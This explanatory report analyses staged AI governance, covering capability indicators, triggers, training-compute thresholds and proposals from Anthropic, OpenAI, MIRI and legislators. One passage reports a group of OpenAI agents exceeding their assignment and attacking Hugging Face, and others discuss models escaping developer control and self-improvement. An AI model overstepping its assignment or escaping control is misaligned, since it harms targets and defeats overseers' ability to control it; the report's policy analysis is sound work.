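# Compute and capability signals for moving AI governance to a stricter stage

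## Governance stages, indicators and triggers

Staged AI governance is regulation that places heavier duties on developers as their AI systems become more capable. Each stage is a set of duties and powers that applies until a stated condition brings in the next set. An early stage might only require developers to publish their safety procedures, while a later one might let a public authority block a model's release. Whoever designs such a scheme has to choose the condition that starts the next stage, find a way to observe whether AI systems have met it, and leave enough time to prepare.

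### Why rules come in stages

Governance is staged because of a timing problem that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that it might be too late to act after a sudden leap in capability. It also suggested early-warning systems, in which new evidence of risk triggers specific measures, as a partial remedy.

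Acting early is risky partly because regulators may not yet know enough to write good rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the company could foresee AI systems helping to produce biological weapons, but not the exact form of the risk or the best way to test for it. Rules written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He reports a similar problem with Anthropic's own voluntary policy, where requirements that matter little can take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort. Statutes are much harder to amend than company policies. Amodei therefore favoured disclosure duties first, now argues for binding tests, and reserves still stricter measures for a time when AI looks more like weaponizable nuclear material than like aircraft.

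Anthropic's CEO is an interested party. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules in order to lock in its dominance. His interest is a reason to be careful about where he would set the thresholds, but the argument about timing does not depend on him.

A writer for Transformer, a publication on AI policy, points out that if legislators start work only when a model has crossed a danger line, and then need another 24 months, the law may arrive too late. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) draws a parallel with early research on global warming and the ozone layer, in which scientists predicted damage before anyone could detect it. If they had waited for proof, they would have lost the time to prevent it.

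Stages ease this dilemma but do not remove it. Legislators can agree on the stricter duties in advance and have them take effect only when a set condition is met, so that the slow part of the work is over when the danger appears. The risk then lies in the choice of condition. If it is too easy to meet, the problems of early rules return, and if AI systems can become dangerous without meeting it, the stricter duties never apply.

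### Indicator, trigger and forecast

Three terms describe how a scheme moves from one stage to the next. To see how they differ, suppose a law requires developers to admit outside testers once any model completes 60 of the 100 tasks in a specified test of computer intrusion.

The indicator is the quantity that shows how far AI has advanced, which here is the number of tasks completed. The trigger is the value at which the next stage begins, which here is 60. A forecast is an estimate of when the indicator will reach the trigger. If the best model completed 22 tasks in January and 38 in July, a straight line through the two results reaches 60 the following March.

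Each of the three can fail separately. If a model completes 60 tasks in November, the duty begins then, and the forecast of March has no legal effect. If faulty tasks make any score above 55 impossible, the indicator is broken and the stage never begins, however dangerous the models become. Even an accurate forecast can come too late to be useful. Suppose the government needs twelve months to find and accredit testers. This is the lead time, the time between deciding to move to a stage and having its rules work in practice. To be ready in March, officials would have had to start the previous March, four months before the July result.

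A trigger can be a number or a stated finding, such as a public authority's conclusion that a model can carry out a network attack unaided. A finding lets the authority weigh several indicators together and discount a faulty one, but it also gives developers more room to dispute the outcome.

### Frontier models and training compute

Staged schemes usually apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) compares definitions based on dangerous capabilities, computation and distance from the best models, and finds no agreement among them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits, covers general-purpose models and systems that are at most a year behind the best ones across a wide range of capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes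 any general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability rather than by a fixed amount of computation, and lets the boundary shift with a model's tools and permissions.

Definitions based on the current frontier are useful for deciding whom the rules cover, but not when the rules should change, because there is always a frontier, whether or not the models on it are dangerous. Starting a new stage requires a threshold that stays fixed until someone decides to change it.

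Training compute was an early choice of fixed mark. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them as the model processes data. The adjustment takes arithmetic, and one floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of it, such as one multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total FLOP that a developer uses to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, separate this total from FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip. Their example is an NVIDIA A100, a processor for AI work with a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, running for one week:

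312 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP

At that rate, about 53,000 such chips would take a week to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and roughly 1,000 would take a year. In practice, chips run below their rated speed, so a developer would need more chips or more time.

The definition doesn't specify which work counts as training. After the main run, called pre-training, developers refine a model in further rounds. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, because refinement usually added about 1 per cent to the total. Apart from one small robotics model, the most it added in the cases they cited was about 14 per cent. A recital of the AI Act also counts refinement and the generation of synthetic training data. Counting only pre-training was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now, because improvements increasingly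 come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, according to Bengio and colleagues.

### The if-then commitment

The best-known way to tie a stricter duty to a future capability is the if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer must delay deployment or further development where necessary until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, set it out in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024.

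Karnofsky calls the triggering capability a tripwire. In his main example, a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological one. His notes specify a person with a college education but no relevant expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a chance of success above, say, 10 per cent.

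Ideally, one group of such people would attempt the task with the model and another without it. That experiment would involve making and releasing weapons, so testers use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, or have human experts play the part of the model to learn which steps are hardest. The simplest substitute is a set of questions on chemistry or biology. Answering questions is easier than guiding someone through the whole process, so a model that does badly on them probably lacks the capability, but a good score is only weak evidence that it has it. Testers must also try hard to get the model's best performance.

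Because the tests are imperfect, a commitment can include a buffer so that it takes effect when the capability seems near. Anthropic's policy at the time required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training compute that also accounts for better methods. The company aimed for a sixfold buffer so that training could safely continue while the tests ran.

In Karnofsky's example, the developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the dangerous advice. It may store the model only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights (the model's learned parameters). Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's training to refuse.

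Karnofsky leaves room for both companies and regulators to make the decisions, and expects the scheme to need outside auditors and legal force in the long run. An article in Transformer describes three arrangements: voluntary promises by companies, laws that require companies to write and keep their own commitments, and commitments that governments write themselves. The article favors the second, arguing that too little is known to fix particular tripwires in law.

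*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes in developers' safety frameworks, classifies four items separately: the threshold, the test method, the role of third parties and the action that a result requires. This is useful because a commitment can look complete while one of them is missing. For example, Google DeepMind's 2024 framework named dangerous capability levels but, as Karnofsky observed, left the company to choose the matching safeguards case by case.

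Karnofsky favors the format first because people who disagree about the future can still agree to it. Those who expect the dangerous capability to arrive soon get early protection, while those who think it is remote accept little more than the cost of testing. He adds that a tripwire gives test designers a definite target, lets companies plan their safeguards in advance, and lets everyone learn what works before governments turn it into regulation. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, supports the point about planning. Drawing on his work as METR's policy director, he thinks companies with such policies hired more people for security and safety than they otherwise would have.

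The paper acknowledges several limitations. The science was immature, and testers will probably never be able to rule out a capability completely. The format suits sudden catastrophes that safeguards can prevent, but not harms that build up through many small incidents. Voluntary promises would not hold back companies racing towards large profits, and incomplete enforcement could put careful companies at a disadvantage. To address this, Karnofsky suggested an escape clause that would release a developer from its commitments if a rival outside the scheme came close to building a more capable model.

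Several of these worries proved justified. Anthropic (2026), reviewing more than two years under its own if-then policy, credits it with stronger safeguards but found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are out before such trials end. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the company also revised the policy because declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have led to very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up many of the earlier commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026),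 treats the change as a question of trust and notes that Karnofsky himself advocated it.

This is a company's account of its own retreat and should be read with some caution, but it is directly relevant to the design of public triggers. A law can address the incentive problem by taking the decision away from the party it would burden. It also has to specify what happens when a test result is ambiguous, because a law cannot resolve that ambiguity.

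### Three families of indicator

Karnofsky's tripwires are based on what a model can do, but other evidence can also trigger a governance stage. The indicators fall into three groups: inputs, abilities and effects on AI research.

Inputs are the resources that go into a model, above all training compute. A developer can estimate training compute at little cost before training starts, and outsiders such as compute providers can check the figure. However, Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

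Tests measure a model's capabilities, which are much more directly related to danger than compute is. But testing can begin only once a model exists, and the results depend on the testers' skill. Painter warned in early 2025 that it was becoming difficult to build tests hard enough to show that a model lacks a capability, and suggested that some triggers might have to rely on usage patterns or incident reports instead.

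Effects on AI research include how much of AI development the systems do themselves and how much this speeds it up. Painter recommends watching these effects because once AI systems can automate AI research, a developer can no longer put a confident upper limit on what its models will soon be able to do, which weakens its assurances about weapons or network attacks. Anthropic's framework *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), published alongside Amodei's essay, also lists automated research as a risk because it could amplify biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks.

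A scheme can use more than one family of indicators. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as a first filter to bring models to the regulator's attention, and capability tests to determine the safeguards they need. Compute, which is easier to measure, then only has to be good enough to justify a closer look.

### The order of the work

Designing a staged scheme involves four tasks, and each depends on the one before it.

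1. **Define the stages.** The duties in the next stage determine how strong the evidence for opening it must be. A false alarm that leads to an extra report costs little; one that blocks a useful model costs a great deal.
2. **Choose and measure an indicator.** The designer also fixes the trigger, names the party that judges whether AI systems have met it, and provides a way to revise it. *Frontier AI Auditing* stresses revision because a metric that works today may work less well in a year.
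3. **Estimate the crossing date.** The estimate should be a range, and officials should compare its early end with the lead time.
4. **Decide.** The responsible party judges whether the trigger has been met, or whether to begin preparations before it is, usually with incomplete evidence.

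## Proposed stages and what would open each one

Published proposals for staged AI governance tend to impose their first duties once a model's training compute reaches a threshold. Developers can calculate that compute before training. The power to stop a model usually depends on a finding that the model is too dangerous. The proposals differ on how much danger that finding requires, who makes it, and whether the authority can step in during training or only at release. Some critics want to ban the most advanced AI now, while others oppose any new stage.

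### Proposals that start from training compute

In 2025 Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, proposed national rules in four phases for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Developers would assess the risks before training, then meet security requirements, then file usage reports and admit auditors to their data centres, and finally pass a check before release. Once a model is covered, the phases broadly follow its development, so a developer takes on the next duty when its own project advances, whether or not AI in general has become more dangerous.

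That makes each duty easy to apply, since a regulator can tell when a company is about to train or release something. It is less useful to a legislature that wants to start with risk assessments and add release gates some years later. The phases put the duties in order, but the legislature would still have to choose a trigger for each addition.

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty in March 2025. It would require developers working above a compute threshold to submit to audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development, the treaty's strictest measure, if it judged the risks unacceptable. The pause depends entirely on that judgment, which developers can't work out in advance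 as they can with the compute threshold.

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, drafted an international agreement to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. MIRI thinks such AI could cause human extinction. The parties would monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. At its rated speed, one A100 chip performs about 10²² FLOP in a year, so a hundred would reach the 10²⁴ limit in the same time. The European Union places extra duties on developers whose training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which MIRI would ban training.

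Appendix C of MIRI's draft describes a staged implementation, in which an agreed ban takes effect step by step rather than being held in reserve until models prove dangerous. The conditions are exact and easy to check against chip records. However, limits this low would stop a good deal of harmless research, and a government will accept that only if it already shares MIRI's view of the danger.

### Anthropic's move from disclosure to mandatory tests

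Anthropic has publicly changed its view of which stage AI has reached. In 2025 it supported laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures, including SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, and in early 2026 it supported SB 315 in Illinois. Amodei explains that disclosure was meant to produce evidence that legislators could use to write narrower and stricter rules once the risks were clearer.

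By June 2026 he thought that moment had come. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much damage frontier models could do to computer security, and therefore to banks, infrastructure and national defence. He believed it left no doubt that AI models had become strategically important tools for countries. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and serious risks from AI systems acting on their own not long after.

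The evidence is strong for network attacks and much weaker for the other risks, where Amodei relies on his expectation that capabilities will keep growing. There is also no agreed score against which to check his finding that AI has left the disclosure stage. The condition for the stage after this one is even looser: stricter measures may become necessary when the most powerful systems threaten humanity as a whole and not "just" public safety.

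The duties of the new stage are far more definite. Anthropic (2026) set them out in its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026. They would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a line some legislators would set at 10²⁶, and that also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Such a developer would have to:

- test its models for risks from biological weapons, network attacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make these worse;
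- publish a safety framework and certify every year that it has followed it;
- publish a risk report at least every six months, and a system card (a document on a model's abilities and tests) when it releases a materially more capable model or weakens its safeguards;
- report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days;
- engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment.

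The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models, and publish a review that includes its disagreements. An agency would reconsider the criteria for coverage at least once a year. Anthropic concedes that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall and suggests that a capability threshold might then make sense, but it doesn't propose one.

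The framework lists options for when an agency could block a model. The agency could act if the developer had failed to publish the required documents, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. Officials can establish all of these from records. The agency could also act if the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards in place. The remedies range from fines to a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

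One optional limit on this power would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The evaluator would then effectively make the decision, because without its adverse finding or an admission from the developer, the agency could punish only procedural violations. Legislators who choose this limit therefore need to consider carefully who selects and pays the evaluator. Anthropic itself warns that companies may seek out lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases.

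The framework also lets governments start with weaker enforcement and reconsider "as model capabilities advance" and as the supply of evaluators improves. This allows for a further stage, but the framework doesn't specify the level of capability or number of evaluators that would open it. A company that must report an incident within 15 days could not tell whether the stricter regime was one year away or ten.

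### The draft bill of October 2026

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft federal bill. The draft is much more specific than the framework about when the government could block a model. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a network attack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

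Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay its evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. If the evaluators found an imminent risk of the listed kinds, they would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the department, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The department could then ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend the model. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

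The bill sets a numerical threshold for harm but not for its likelihood. Suppose evaluators believe that one model has a 60 per cent chance of contributing to an attack that injures 60 people this year, and that another has a 1 per cent chance of contributing to an epidemic that kills 100,000. The expected number of victims is 36 for the attack and 1,000 for the epidemic. Both harms exceed the limit of 50, but a judge could reasonably call the attack imminent and the epidemic too remote. Karnofsky's tripwire for biological weapons, by contrast, included a probability of success of around 10 per cent. Precedent wouldn't help the judge much either, since Baker Botts found no AI incident so far that caused over $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

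Automated AI research, the fourth risk in the June framework, is not among the grounds for blocking a model. The Department of Commerce could not block a model solely for making AI development several times faster. It would have to show that the model also brought one of the three listed dangers close.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives, and arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Recent events give the second claim some support. CNA notes that in June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, without any such statute. Under the draft, the government could do this only through the courts. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think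 tank, was at first less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, though also weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

One argument for such a narrow gate is that an administration could use a general power to suspend models against companies it dislikes. Anthropic, which the Trump administration barred from the Pentagon in February, has more reason than most to fear this. Requiring a single department, a public court and a stated level of harm makes abuse harder, but it also slows legitimate intervention. Overriding some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting would also remove a fallback. In June, Anthropic had opposed any override unless the federal regime was at least as strong as the toughest measures in its framework.

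### Tying the pace of development to safety

The bill would let the government react to a dangerous model. Amodei's essays of autumn 2026 go further, proposing that developers slow down before such a model exists. The idea had already appeared in July in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on risk prevention can keep up.

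Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as models began to help build their successors. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had gone beyond their assignment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack did little tangible damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

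NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes the checkpoints he had in mind. When a model reaches a defined capability threshold, its developer would have to produce evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it. This reverses the burden of proof in the October draft, which lets a model go ahead unless the government shows that it is dangerous. At a checkpoint, unclear evidence would hold the model back. Because capability tests are often inconclusive, this difference may matter more than exactly where the threshold is set.

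On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the idea into an outline for legislation with five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers at or near the frontier would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or begin to use one internally, as well as at release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, under a defined administrative procedure.
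3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee, an arrangement that Parekh (2026), in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, compares to bank supervision.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that passes certain capability levels without matching gains in safety and security.

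The outline moves the point of control from release to training and internal use. This closes a large gap, because a developer can use a model it never sells to speed up its own research. The outline also differs greatly from the October draft, which had a single court and required imminent harm. The essay appeared only six weeks after the press reported on that draft.

The waiting period is the most concrete of the new measures. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. Amodei thinks that no model can yet create its successor without people, but that one may be able to soon. METR had reported earlier that month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The wait would give researchers time to study a new model before it starts work on the next, and the responsible agency could extend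 the wait, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News (2026).

Anthropic has begun its own, shorter version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. The company also delayed pre-training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model pursues the aims its developers intend), and says it will wait longer if progress is disappointing. These are experiments, and Anthropic judges its own progress. Earlier in the year it dropped a pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate, which gives legislators good reason to want the rule in a statute.

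Amodei agrees that voluntary steps are not enough, because a single company that drops out can endanger the public. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October while Anthropic was holding back.

Sympathetic readers found the outline thin on enforcement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but asks who will audit them and who will decide whether they are good enough. He points out that Anthropic's compliance document for California's SB 53 is separate from its own policy, so a company can satisfy the law with one document while operating under another. He also doubts that embedded evaluators have the access they were promised, because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

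OpenAI has published a similar plan. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they go beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI would measure capability chiefly by perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts a text:

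perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words or word fragments in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th one before seeing it. If a model gives every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5.

Perplexity is continuous and hard to exhaust, unlike a test with a fixed list of tasks. But it measures general ability, so a regulator can't use it to tell whether a model could help make a weapon. Regulators could also compare results across companies only if the companies used the same texts and divided them into fragments in a similar way. OpenAI has published its own progress on perplexity, but its plan gives no value for any threshold.

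### The case for a ban now

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think it is too late for gradual measures. Common Dreams reports that their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. The pause would need no capability trigger, since it would begin when the act became law.

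Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, make the best argument for this approach. They argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model may pose later, so companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. If they are right, every trigger that depends on a capability test is flawed, and better drafting won't fix it.

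Other critics think the proposed delays are too small to matter. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, said nothing in Amodei's plan would keep AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop, not slow down a little. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that self-improvement takes six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach the level he fears. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Six of the proposed legal waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, a more serious delay but still a short time to solve problems that have been open for years.

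Amodei calls a stop infeasible and undesirable. He wants to prevent authoritarian states from building the most powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that the worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause by one country. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that all the relevant parties joined, and finds no explanation of why Amodei is so confident about safety.

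A ban still requires a measurement, because someone has to decide whether a system surpasses human intellectual capabilities, and existing systems already do so in some fields but fall short in others. A temporary pause can begin without that decision, but Congress would later need some way to tell whether its new regulations were good enough for development to resume. The pause does change the default, since development stops while the evidence is missing.

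### The case against new stages

Opponents of further regulation doubt the regulator more than the risks. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He adds that large developers can afford the lawyers such rules require and would end up writing the rules themselves, which would hurt newcomers. Freedom Bunker, which reports his remarks, is a partisan outlet, but the concern is an old one in regulation. Amodei raises a version of it himself, granting that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs.

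The size limits in the June framework partly address this. A start-up that earns $50 million and spends $200 million a year on research would have no duties under it, whatever it trained. But the start-up would take on those duties as it grew into a real competitor, when an established firm with a compliance department would have the advantage.

President Trump objects that strict rules would let China catch up, the Greek outlet Infocom reports. Amodei's essay puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most. If each day of waiting shortened that lead by a day, a six-month lead would last for two or three waits of 60 to 90 days, and a twelve-month lead for four to six. The real loss would be smaller, because a developer can continue its research with older models during the wait. Even so, a wait after every generation would use up a good part of the lead within a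 few years unless something also slowed Chinese developers. Amodei proposes restricting exports of chips and chip-making equipment, blocking Chinese access to data centres abroad, and protecting model weights from theft, so how much of the lead his speed limit would use up depends on how well those controls work.

The opponents can also veto legislation for now. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

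### Whether the conditions are as precise as the duties

OpenAI published a staged proposal in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, criticised it for defining its duties more precisely than the conditions that would trigger them. The same criticism applies to several of the other schemes.

| Proposal and stage | Duty | Opening condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
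| Belfield: four phases | Risk assessment; security; usage reports and audits; release gate | Training compute above a set line, then each step in the model's development | National regulator |
| Conditional treaty: audits | Audits of models, security and governance | Training compute above a set line | AI safety institutes oversee the audits |
| Conditional treaty: pause | Stop development | Unacceptable risk | Network of AI safety institutes |
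| MIRI: monitoring | Accept monitoring of training | More than 10²² FLOP | Parties to the agreement |
| MIRI: ban | Do not train | More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Parties to the agreement |
| Anthropic, June: testing | Tests, six-monthly risk reports, outside evaluation | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, plus large revenue or research spending | Agency, which reviews the criteria yearly |
| Anthropic, June: blocking | Stop or restrict deployment | Faults of procedure, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Agency, possibly through a court |
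| Draft bill, October | Suspend the model | Imminent risk of over 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Federal judge, at the request of the Department of Commerce |
| Amodei, November: speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a model to improve later ones | "Significantly greater capabilities" | Agency can extend the wait |
| Amodei, November: pacing | Match capability with safety and security | Capability thresholds without stated values | Public authorities |
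| OpenAI: capability thresholds | Demonstrate sufficient safeguards | Successive thresholds, measured mainly by perplexity, without stated values | Shared standards, applied with some judgement |
| Casar and Sanders | Pause advanced AI; never build superintelligence | Enactment of the law | Congress |

The conditions for opening a stage are most precise when they are based on compute. MIRI's compute thresholds and Anthropic's criteria for coverage leave little to dispute except what counts as training. Conditions become less precise as the duties get heavier. The most serious power in the conditional treaty depends on the word "unacceptable", and the fifth of Amodei's principles depends on thresholds that nobody has yet set. Among the blocking powers, only the October draft's has a clear condition, which its critics dislike because it is so hard to meet.

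Some of this vagueness is defensible. An essay or a set of principles comes before a bill, and a number chosen too early can be wrong for years. OpenAI admits that its standards will require judgement. The June framework offers a sensible compromise: it sets a number for now, requires a yearly review, and names the body that may change the number. But neither Amodei's fifth principle nor OpenAI's plan includes a trigger that a reviewer could revise.

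The duty under the speed limit is clear, but much of the detail still has to be worked out. If a statute defined "significantly greater capabilities" as a score at least 5 per cent above that of the developer's previous model on a named test, a developer could train ten models in a row, each scoring 4 per cent higher than the one before, without triggering the wait. The tenth would score 48 per cent higher than the model the developer started with. The legislature could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period. It would still have to choose the test, say who runs it, and decide what happens when two competent testers get different results.

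## Setting a training-compute line

A regulator can avoid most disputes between testers by attaching a duty to training compute, because a developer can calculate it from a few numbers before training starts. The compute line is the amount above which the duty applies. Lawmakers have to decide where to set the line, which operations count toward it, and who may change it later.

### Calculating a model's compute

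For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Two of these process the token, as the computer multiplies the parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

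Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This model would fall between lines of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. With the same number of parameters, the developer could stay under the lower line by stopping training at about 8.3 trillion tokens, and would need about 83 trillion to reach the higher one.

Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters count toward training compute. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both lines. Mistakenly counting the full trillion would give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

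The figure can also be estimated from chip records. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 20,000 A100 chips need about 83 days to perform 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company that rents out the chips can make this estimate without learning anything about the model's design. If the developer has reported a much lower total, the regulator has a reason to ask questions.

Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard method for counting training compute. They recommend an established one, but think the details matter little because the compute of the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30 per cent error equals only about two months of growth. That is accurate enough for a regulator planning its workload, but a developer whose estimate is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP needs a more exact count to know whether the law applies.

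The formula also fits pre-training better than later rounds of refinement. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Producing the attempts takes computation too, even if the developer discards most of them. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds the bill's line of 10²⁶, while pre-training alone would not.

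Heim and Koessler had two practical reasons for counting only pre-training. Research on how performance rises with compute had measured pre-training, and companies often refine the same model many times, so someone would have to keep recalculating the total. But they also cite estimates that refinement can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If a developer gets that improvement with 1 per cent more compute, the model's total will barely rise, even under a law that counts every operation.

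### Why regulators start with compute

Compute is useful to a regulator mainly because it is related to capability and can be known early. Researchers have found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text. More compute brings lower loss, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler add that people use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so their failures do more damage.

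The line is also fairly hard to evade. A developer can stay under it by training with less compute, but that usually produces a weaker model, which is partly the rule's aim. Because compute costs money, a high line also exempts most small developers without a separate size test.

Some models trained with a great deal of compute may be harmless, and some small ones may be harmful, so Heim and Koessler want the line to serve only as a first filter. Suppose 100 models exceed a line and testing finds 90 of them harmless. If the rule only requires testing, developers will have tested those 90 models unnecessarily, but a ban on release would keep 90 harmless products off the market.

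Heim and Koessler do allow safeguards based on compute alone as a precaution, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. This would suit a legislature that worries about the months between the end of training and the first reliable test results.

Other indicators track risk more closely than training compute. Heim and Koessler name direct estimates of risk, capability tests and effective compute, but all are much harder to measure. The number of users indicates how far the effects of a failure could spread, but nobody knows it before release. It could still work as a second condition, to cover widely used models that fall below the compute line.

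### The European Union's presumption

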